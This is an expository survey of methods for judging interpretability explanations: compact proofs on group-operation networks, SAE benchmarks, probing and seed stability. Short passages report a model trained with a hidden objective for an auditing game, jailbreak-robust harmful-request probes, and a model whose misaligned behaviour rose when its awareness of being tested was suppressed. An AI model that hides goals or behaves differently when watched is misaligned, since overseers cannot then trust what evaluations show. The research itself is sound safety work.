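Every permutation of three objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection of an equilateral triangle, which rearranges its corners. A 2 × 2 matrix ρ(a) can describe this movement, and multiplying ρ(a) by ρ(b) gives ρ(ab). Such an assignment of matrices is a representation of the group. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network works in three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
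2. Its hidden neurons multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. It scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c.

If c is the right answer, the product in the last step is the identity matrix, which has a trace of 2. If c is a wrong answer, the product is either a rotation by 120 degrees, with a trace of −1, or a reflection, with a trace of 0. The right answer therefore gets the highest score.

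In a network trained on S₅, the scores predicted from two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the outputs. Removing the part of the hidden activations that encodes the larger matrix (4 × 4) raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with 4.79 for random guessing.

In the coset explanation, a neuron tests whether ab moves a particular card to a particular position. Take the card in position 1 and ask whether it ends up in position 3. Suppose b moves it from position 1 to position p, and a moves whatever is in position q to position 3. The card ends up in position 3 exactly when p = q. A neuron can test this by giving each position a value, such as v(1) = 1, v(2) = 0 and v(3) = −1, and computing

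max(0, v(q) − v(p))

If the result is positive, p and q differ, so the network can lower the score of every answer that moves card 1 to position 3. If the result is zero, p and q may still differ, because the neuron also outputs zero when the difference is negative. Other neurons with different values cover those cases. The permutations b that share a value of p form a coset, as do the permutations a that share a value of q. Stander and colleagues found that the input to almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of some subgroup (a smaller group inside the full one).

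A neuron's weights can be built from the entries of a representation's matrices and also be constant on cosets, so the two observations about the weights are compatible. The explanations conflict over what the hidden layer computes. In the matrix explanation, the neurons jointly compute ρ(ab), and no single neuron has to mean anything. In the coset explanation, each neuron tests one fact about ab, and the network identifies the answer from many such tests without multiplying any matrices.

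Stander and colleagues tested the coset explanation by reversing the sign of the numbers that the neurons receive from one of the two permutations, and accuracy fell to 0%. When they reversed the signs for both permutations, accuracy stayed at 100%. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the experiment on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group these numbers form has no subgroups that the coset method could use, yet accuracy was 0% after one reversal and 99.69% after both. The intervention therefore supports the coset explanation only weakly, since networks that cannot be using cosets respond in nearly the same way.

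### How a proof scores an explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a different kind of test. A researcher turns the explanation into a verifier, a program that reads the network's weights and returns a number B. A mathematical argument shows that, for any network, B is never higher than the true accuracy A. The test then gives two scores:

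tightness = B / A,  cost = number of arithmetic operations the verifier performs

The cost is a proxy for the length of the proof, since the proof is mainly a record of the program's run. A false explanation can only weaken the bound B, not make it too high, because the argument does not assume that the explanation is true.

Two trivial verifiers work without any explanation of the network. One always returns 0, which is a correct lower bound but useless. The other runs the network on every possible input, which gives a perfectly tight bound but takes a great deal of computation. A good explanation should let a verifier get a high bound with little computation.

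Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. They found that the network's only attention head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the number one below it, and copies the numbers it attends to. They used different amounts of this explanation in different proofs.

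| Proof | What it takes from the explanation | Average guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) |
| Cubic | the separate paths through the network, and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters | 95.31% | 2²⁵ (34 million) |
| Best sub-cubic | also, that attention depends mainly on the size of the number attended to | 70.2% | 2²¹ (2 million) |

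The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on the relevant simple sequences, it is also right on the sequences that mix them. Compared with checking every sequence, this proof guarantees 4.6 percentage points less accuracy but takes about four million times fewer operations. The sub-cubic proof reduces the operations by another factor of 16 but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 more points. Neither proof is better overall, because the method doesn't specify how much guaranteed accuracy is worth giving up to save computation. It ranks one explanation above another only if the first does at least as well on both measures and better on one.

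The proof must cover the worst case for any part of the network that the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, since it amounts to replacing the unexplained parts with whatever values do the most damage. The experimenter no longer has to choose between replacing them with zero and replacing them with their mean.

### The verdict on the group networks

Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on S₅. Their verifiers use the explanation to build an idealised network and calculate the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer in that network. They then calculate a limit on how much the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised ones, and count an input as correct if the lead is larger than this limit. A lead of 10 is enough if the limit is 6, but not if it is 12, even if the real network gives the right answer.

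The verifier for the coset explanation could not guarantee accuracy above 0% in any experiment. The idealised network's lead was above zero, but smaller than the possible difference between the idealised and real networks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the explanation. It does not determine which values the network uses. Many choices of values cancel when p = q, but some also nearly cancel when p and q differ, which would make the network perform badly. The explanation also leaves much of the output layer unspecified.

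They did not build a separate verifier for the matrix explanation, so the proofs don't show how the two original explanations compare. They object that the matrix explanation treats the crucial step, in which the neurons multiply two matrices, as a black box.

Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation that keeps parts of the first two. They call a set of vectors a ρ-set if a representation rearranges the vectors among themselves, as the matrices for S₃ rearrange the three corners of a triangle. In their explanation, the network has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors in the ρ-set, and all these neurons use the same set of values v. There are nine pairs for the triangle and 25 for the smallest such circuit in S₅.

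For three cards, each possible answer c in effect receives a penalty for each card. Suppose c moves a card from position i to position j, b moves the same card from i to p, and a moves a card from q to j. The penalty for that card is max(0, v(q) − v(p)). For the right answer, p = q for every card, so the total penalty is zero. For a wrong answer, p and q differ for at least one card. Across the three cards, p and q each take every position once, so the differences v(q) − v(p) add up to zero. If the three values are distinct, the differences cannot all be zero, so at least one is positive and the total penalty is positive. With the values 1, 0 and −1, the five wrong answers receive total penalties of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2.

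The penalty depends only on how c differs from the right answer, so the lead is the same for every pair of permutations. The verifier can therefore check the idealised network on one pair instead of all 14,400. It still has to bound the difference between the idealised network and the real one, which takes most of the verification time.

| Verifier | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean running time |
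|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |
| ρ-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-sets, the 55 networks that fit the explanation | 91.7% | not given separately |

The average is 50.4% because the bounds are near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. When Wu and colleagues inspected the weights, they found that 45 networks did not fit their explanation. In some of these, the neurons did not share the same values, and in others some pairs of vectors were missing. For S₄, 48% of networks did not fit, and for A₅, the group of 60 even permutations of five objects, 78% did not.

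Every network that Wu and colleagues examined had the regularities that the two earlier teams had reported, including the networks that the third explanation did not fit. Wu and colleagues say they discovered the gap in their understanding by trying and failing to prove good bounds. Attempting a proof can reveal such a gap, which is an advantage over tests that only confirm a pattern in the weights.

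The ρ-set explanation also has some support that doesn't depend on proofs. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another of the same dimension. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

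The result is strong evidence for the third explanation in about half of the S₅ networks, but much weaker evidence against the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a bound of 0% may come from unnecessarily harsh assumptions in the verifier, and that turning an informal explanation into a proof is an informal step. They also wrote the verifiers for both their own explanation and the rival one. A supporter of the coset explanation might find a better proof, although that proof would probably have to fill the same gaps.

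### Whether the test is neutral between units

A verifier takes in weights and returns a bound, so scores can be compared whether an explanation refers to neurons, latents or parameter components. Both explanations being compared must also account for the network's accuracy on the same fixed set of inputs. This makes the test uniform, unlike reconstruction error.

The accuracy a proof guarantees depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof, as well as on the explanation. In Gross and colleagues' experiments, leaving one algebraic trick out of the sub-cubic proof cut the guaranteed accuracy from 70.2% to 34.9%, with about the same number of operations. In another proof, a cruder way of bounding the errors cut the guarantee from 63.3% to 0.0003%. The explanation of the network was the same each time, so a bound shows only that an explanation is at least that good.

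Some units also make proofs easier. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows why, using crosscoders, which are like SAEs but use one set of latents to rebuild the activations of several layers. Calculating the effect of each latent on an MLP separately takes little compute. However, several latents usually feed into the same neuron, and their effects do not simply add up because the neuron's function is nonlinear. The proof has to allow for the error from adding them. Neurons avoid this problem at the nonlinear step because the function acts on each one separately. Comparing units by proofs of this kind could therefore favor neurons over latents because of that step, even if the latents describe the network's concepts better.

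Whether an explanation leads to a meaningful guarantee can also depend on which measure of performance the researcher picks. When Wu and colleagues adapted their proofs to bound the networks' loss instead of accuracy, they got no meaningful guarantees.

The computation needed to check a proof is also only one measure of simplicity, and it can be measured in several ways. In theory, the ρ-set verifier's advantage over brute force grows in proportion to the number of permutations, which is 120 for S₅, but the measured running time fell only by a factor of three. The running time excludes the work of finding the explanation. For each network, Wu and colleagues ran an automated search several times and kept the version that gave the best bound.

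Gross and colleagues also counted how many free parameters each proof leaves unexplained. This count tends to fall as proofs get shorter, but not always. One proof, which simplifies the attention calculation further, leaves about half as many parameters unexplained as the best sub-cubic proof but takes about twice as many operations. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) also scores faithfulness and complexity together, but it bases complexity on description length instead of proof length.

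### Larger networks

The main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger networks is that worst-case errors accumulate. If a layer can magnify an incoming error by at most a factor K, then

error after this layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 1, the limit on the total error is 1 after the first layer, 3 after the second and 1,023 after the tenth. The actual errors may largely cancel, but we can't assume this in a proof without a reason. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with a one-layer network. When they simplified three of its matrices separately, the worst-case error for the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and they suggest replacing guarantees with estimates of the typical case.

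Another obstacle is that researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a general procedure that could turn any suitable crosscoder into a proof. So far the guarantees are vacuous for a whole model but not for a single MLP layer.

The same work uses the error term from the proof as a training penalty, which pushes crosscoders towards having one dominant latent at each neuron. The experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. In its middle layer, keeping only the dominant latent at each neuron preserved 63% of the loss recovered by the full crosscoder, compared with 10% without the penalty. A stronger penalty halved the loss recovered by the full crosscoder. This training may make proofs practical for more networks, but it also gives these latents an advantage over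 ordinary neurons on the test, as SAEs have on reconstruction error.

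## Fruitfulness as prediction and as practical use

An explanation can be fruitful by predicting something about the network that researchers did not use to build the explanation, or by helping someone with a task, such as detecting harmful requests. Kuhn meant something close to the first, since he wanted a theory to reveal new phenomena or relationships. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count both as fruitfulness, although their formula covers only the first. Most tests of interpretability methods measure practical usefulness.

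A unit can be useful in practice even when its explanation predicts its behaviour badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found an SAE latent that picked out the Italian items in a dataset almost perfectly. A language model had labelled the same latent "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone could use this latent to detect references to Italy, even though its published explanation is wrong.

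### Predicting what a unit responds to

The most common test of prediction is automated interpretation. A language model reads some texts that activate a latent and describes the latent in words. It then uses the description to predict which texts in a new mixture will activate the latent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured an average score of 0.84 for a published SAE of Gemma-2-2B.

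This test uses new data, but it predicts the activity of a unit that the method itself defined. A high score shows that the unit is easy to describe, but the network may not use it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs with baselines with random features, and Chanin reports that the baselines matched trained SAEs on automated interpretation. The average score can also mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that it weights every latent equally, so a few uninterpretable latents barely lower it even if they are active on a great deal of text.

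A failed prediction can be more informative than a good score. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a latent labeled "mentions of living rooms". They used AUC to measure how well it separated sentences with the phrase from sentences without it. AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 for guessing). The latent scored 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. They then had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one. The label implied that the latent would respond to living rooms in any language, and the failure of that prediction shows that the latent mainly responds to an English phrase.

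### Detecting a concept and producing it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of SAE latents with simpler ways of controlling a model. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE latents. A language model wrote responses that included each concept, and each concept had 144 labelled examples for training and about 72 for testing. The test examples included difficult negatives, in which a related word appeared in a different sense.

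Each method had two tasks. In concept detection, it had to tell which texts contained the concept. In steering, it had to make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. Methods based on activations did this by adding a multiple of some direction to the activations. A judge model then rated the answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of these ratings:

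score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a 0 on any rating makes the score 0. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and tested it on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights | – | 0.615 |
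| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means is the simplest of the methods that use activations. It takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the SAE latents on both tasks.

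Much of the SAEs' poor result in detection came from the labels. When Wu and colleagues chose latents using the training examples instead of the labels, the average AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary often contained a suitable latent with a different label. But a method's usefulness for detection is a poor guide to its usefulness for steering, and vice versa. The latents chosen from training examples were slightly worse at steering, and linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering.

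In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested whether better labels would also improve steering. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag posts by topic. For each latent and each tag, they measured how well the latent's activity in a post predicted the tag. They discarded rare tags and latents that had little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. With tags from several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents worked about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but still worse than prompting.

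This is only a partial answer to *AxBench*. Jørgensen and Hansen tested the best latents they could find, while the LoRA score is an average over *AxBench*'s own concepts. Prompting also did better on their concepts than on *AxBench*'s, so theirs were probably easier. They reply that easier concepts alone would not explain why the gap between latents and prompting nearly closed on the rating for including the concept.

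Their experiment is more interesting as a test of prediction. A latent that is active on posts about baseball will not necessarily make the model write about baseball when its activity is increased. But increasing a latent usually did have the matching effect, even when they left out the step that selected latents for their effect on the output. The label came from one kind of observation and correctly predicted another, which is much closer to what Kuhn meant by fruitfulness than a high task score is.

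### Latents as probes

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether latents help with classification. They collected 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or happy tweets. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on the latents that differed most between the two classes, and their main baseline was a logistic regression on the original activations. They expected latents to help most when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test examples differed in kind from the training examples.

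To make the comparison fair, they imagined a researcher who picks the best of several methods on validation data and then applies it to the test data. They asked whether adding SAE probes to those methods improved the test results. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result would have been slightly worse than without SAE probes. SAE probes gave no consistent improvement in the harder conditions either.

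An earlier study by Trenton Bricken and others reported a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak baseline may explain it. Their own SAE probes, which used only the last token of each text, beat the baselines about 2% of the time. When they let SAE probes use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also gave the baselines a suitable way to combine tokens. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they looked for a stronger baseline.

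Smith and colleagues reported a similar failure in 2025 on a practically important task. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training. They hoped that a probe using only a few latents would ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so generalise better. The final test used datasets and jailbreaks that were absent from the training data.

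A linear probe on the original activations was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE latent could not fit the training data, but about 20 together could. They did well on new examples of the same kind but clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

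One possible explanation for this result is that the model has no single concept of harmful intent, and the linear probe succeeds by combining many concepts. An SAE could then describe the network correctly and still do worse than the probe. Smith and colleagues mention this possibility. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found in *SynthSAEBench* that SAE probes also do poorly on artificial activations built so that every feature is a direction. Faults in the SAEs are therefore enough to produce poor results, though they may not be the whole cause in language models.

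The probes in these studies predict facts about the text, such as whether a headline was on the front page, so the studies do not test whether an explanation predicts the network's behaviour. Smith and colleagues, for example, label a request as harmful whether or not the model refuses it. A good probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not what the network does with it.

### Rankings within one kind of unit

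*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, including reconstruction, automated interpretation, probing with a few latents, and unlearning (removing a model's knowledge of a subject while preserving the rest). One design, the Matryoshka SAE, learns general and specific latents together. It was slightly worse than the leading designs at reconstructing activations with few active latents, but often the best at separating concepts. Ranking the SAEs only by reconstruction and sparsity would not have shown this advantage.

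Two of the measures have since proved unreliable. The first, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender as a clue to profession. The researcher ablates the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. The second, targeted probe perturbation, ablates the latents for one class, such as one profession, and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse.

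Chanin tested the measures on artificial data with known features. He trained 35 SAEs on it and built a perfect one from the true features. Spurious correlation removal, at its standard setting, ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the trained ones. In Gemma-2-2B, with 500 latents ablated, scores on both measures fell over the course of training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. The Matryoshka design's lead on these two measures is therefore weak evidence in its favor, although it also led on others.

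The most reliable measure was a version of the probing test by Kantamneni and colleagues, probably because it uses 113 datasets instead of five. Even it had trouble separating SAEs of similar design. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE from three random starting points, and on several of the other measures a different variant scored best for each starting point. A variant can therefore score best in a single run of the benchmark more or less by chance.

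### Finding what nobody was looking for

A defender of SAEs can accept most of these results. Probes and difference in means need labelled examples, so someone must already have thought of the concept. An SAE learns its latents without labels, so it could reveal concepts nobody would have thought to look for. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say the two kinds of method can complement each other. Karvonen and colleagues add that measures based on labelled concepts cover only a small fraction of an SAE's latents.

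Some evidence supports this defence. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent active on ungrammatical sentences often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, an established dataset of grammatical judgments. Many of the sentences where they disagreed were in fact ungrammatical. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority verdict differed from 25% of the original labels. In another dataset, meant to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's, a latent for punctuation was a good classifier. This led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space.

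They later reproduced both discoveries with logistic regression. Here too, most of the CoLA sentences that were labelled grammatical but that the regression marked as ungrammatical were in fact ungrammatical. The latent was more accurate than the regression on mislabelled sentences but about equally accurate overall, so it must have been less accurate on the rest.

This weakens the case for SAEs, but the comparison somewhat favors the baseline. The researchers already knew what was wrong with the datasets when they tried it, and an error is easier to find the second time. Smith and colleagues also used latents to find accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts. They think they could probably have found these without an SAE, given more time. Saving time is an advantage, though a smaller one than finding something that other methods cannot.

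An SAE's usefulness also depends on how many of the network's features it finds. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, in an artificial setting with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. If SAEs trained on language models also miss many features, a researcher who finds no latent for a concept can't conclude that the network lacks it.

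Auditing tests are a better way to measure discovery, because the investigators do not know the answer. Researchers plant a behaviour in a model, and teams or AI agents with different tools try to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. Three teams found it, using SAEs, analysis of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour, among other methods. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. The successful teams had the network's weights and its training data, so the result does not show how much the SAE latents contributed. To compare two kinds of unit, researchers would need teams or agents whose tools differ only in the units. Agents make this more practical, because a researcher can repeat the same search many times.

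### What success on a task can show

Usefulness is a flawed criterion for judging explanations because a method can be useful without explaining anything. Prompting won the steering test in *AxBench*, but prompting does not explain how the network produces its answer. Jørgensen and Hansen note that the comparison can seem unfair because the model was trained to follow instructions. Counting words was almost as good at detection as the best-chosen latents, even though it does not use the network. These results are good reasons not to choose latents for steering or detection, but they do not show that latents misdescribe the network.

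A latent can succeed at a task for reasons that have little to do with its explanation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent labelled as responding to strings of numbers could pick out headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.78. The latent was probably responding to an accidental feature of the dataset.

The other fault is that the choice of task favours some units. Karvonen and colleagues tested classifiers that used only a few units and found that SAE latents worked much better than individual entries of the residual stream. This test rewards any unit that stands for one recognisable concept. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the baseline use all the entries at once, it beat the latents. In Mueller and colleagues' test of causal variables, selected entries of the residual stream did better than selected latents. The ranking of units depends on the task and on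 the number of units allowed.

Tasks can also favour latents. In one earlier experiment with little labelled data, ablating SAE latents was better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for search patterns. Smith and colleagues call the few successes of this kind somewhat niche or contrived, because SAEs probably capture such simple concepts easily. Editing a model's weights would similarly favour parameter components. Tasks chosen by supporters of each unit would be fairer than any single task, but someone would still have to decide how much each task matters.

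### Proxy tasks or full understanding

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept usefulness as the standard. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), they describe how their team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now choose problems they think must be solved for advanced AI to go well, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for those problems and can be tested on today's models. They advise starting with simple methods such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new methods only when these fail.

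Smith and colleagues, who include Nanda, had already given much of the argument for this. They doubt that SAEs find a network's true concepts, and are unsure whether such concepts exist. An approximate explanation could still help people discover whether a model is only pretending to share their goals. But without a known right answer, researchers need some other sign that a method is improving. If SAEs will eventually help with such ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible. Smith and colleagues gave SAEs a lower priority because their own probing results were negative, other groups had also found negative results in probing, unlearning and steering, and there were so few successes. They did not think their probing results alone justified the change.

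This is a sensible way to decide what to work on, but it is less convincing as a way to decide which explanation is right. A team that needs to detect harmful requests should use the linear probe, whatever the network's real units are. If the probe works by combining many concepts, though, its success gives no reason to treat its direction as a unit.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the pragmatic position, but points out that the proposal does not explain how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the goal behind it. A second objection concerns the proposal's example of a success, an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Subtracting a direction associated with the model's awareness of being tested raised its score for misaligned behaviour from 0% to 8%. The 8% figure is more believable, but researchers could not tell from the score alone whether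 subtracting the direction had revealed the model's normal behaviour or disturbed it. An explanation of what the direction does would help to settle this.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a field cannot pursue understanding and performance side by side, because work on improving the performance metric crowds out work on understanding. One example it gives is a type of tool that describes a model's activations in words. A reader cannot trace which part of the activation led to the description, and the tool may describe thoughts that the model never had.

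Another argument for aiming at full understanding is historical. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests that nobody could have predicted how Newton's mechanics or Darwin's theory would change the world, especially before the theories existed. A rule requiring early practical results might have stopped both. But supporters of an unsuccessful programme could make the same argument. It gives some researchers a reason to keep working on full understanding, but it does not favour any particular unit.

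In 2026, Isabelle Lee and others argued that researchers should instead judge methods by whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. This standard returns to fruitfulness as prediction. It also avoids the problem with prompting, because someone can control a model with a prompt without claiming anything about the model's mechanism.

To compare two units by this standard, supporters of each could state in advance how likely the model is to fail on each of 100 new prompts. Suppose it fails on 20. A forecaster who knows only the overall failure rate gives every prompt a probability of 20%, and needs an average of 0.72 bits per prompt to record the outcomes. A forecaster whose explanation leads them to give 80% to the prompts that fail and 5% to the rest needs only 0.12 bits. The choice of unit does not affect the scoring, since both sides are predicting failures on the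 same prompts.

A strong baseline is as important here as it was for probes. Someone who has only noticed that the model fails on long prompts might need 0.15 bits, and knowledge of the network's interior would then have added almost nothing. The test would also need prompts for which the two explanations make different predictions. If both predict the same failures, researchers could also remove a part of the network that is important according to only one explanation, and ask each side to predict the result.

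## Whether a method finds the same units again

Every test so far scores units that a method has already produced. Researchers can also run the method again on the same network and check whether it finds the same units. Kuhn did not list this kind of stability among his criteria, but it matters because the network is unchanged between runs, so any difference in the units must come from something in the method. A unit that appears in only one run is therefore hard to attribute to the network.

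One of Hu and colleagues' principles for interpretability is to look for what stays the same. If individual parts vary while some larger structure persists, the larger structure may be the better unit. They cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same during training and across model sizes, although the components carrying it out changed.

### A new random seed

A number called the seed determines the random weights an SAE starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seeds differed.

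Latents come in no particular order, so latent 5 in one SAE may correspond to latent 20,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose therefore used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the latents one to one in the way that maximizes their average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Each latent has one direction that it reads from the activations and another that it adds to the reconstruction. A latent counted as shared if matching on each direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 both times. This threshold allows the directions to be up to 46 degrees apart, but it is far above chance, because two random directions in 768 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.1.

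Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same Pythia layer with different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds and seemed to be levelling off above zero.

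Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on automated interpretation. The closest partner the algorithm could assign to it had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to word fragments. A researcher who trains only one SAE therefore probably misses interpretable latents that another seed would have produced. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

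Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a less discouraging picture. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active on any token. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated

reappearance rate = number of other SAEs with a latent at a cosine of 0.7 or more / 95

The average was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Of the latents, 52% were stable and 10% were unstable. More training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8%. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions that latents add to the reconstruction.

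The unstable latents also mattered less to the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

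An unstable latent can still reflect something real. Suppose part of the network's activity can fall anywhere in a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can rebuild any point in the plane with at most two latents active. But each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other set, a cosine of 0.5, so no latent has a match even though both SAEs found the same plane.

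Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial activations built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly whatever the seed, but latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable latents of one SAE spanned approximately the same space as those of another. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the space takes up the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would capture roughly 60% of the squared length of a typical direction. Finding such a space again is therefore much easier than finding a single latent again. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they have not shown that every unstable latent arises in this way.

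### A larger dictionary

Leask and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is no alternative set), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit can be divided into smaller ones). The experiments with seeds are relevant to uniqueness, and Leask and colleagues devised a test for each of the other two properties.

Their test for completeness is SAE stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one:

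1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the most similar direction in the smaller SAE.
2. Call the latent novel if the cosine is below 0.7, and a reconstruction latent otherwise.
3. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE one at a time.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller SAE that resembles it, and swap each linked group for its counterpart.

The additions and the swaps both lowered reconstruction error on average. By repeating these steps, Leask and colleagues moved gradually from a GPT-2 SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288. In the first transition, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents had no close counterpart. One of these was for the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher when this latent was active than when it was not, about twice the increase for the larger SAE. The smaller SAE was therefore missing information, not just describing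 the same information more coarsely. The boundary between novel and reconstruction latents is partly a choice, though, since Leask and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.4 for Gemma 2 after exploratory analysis.

A meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the dictionary of another SAE, can test whether latents are atomic. One meta-SAE learned 2,304 meta-latents from the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 SAE's dictionary, and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A language model then described each meta-latent by what the latents rebuilt with it had in common. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, another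 language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

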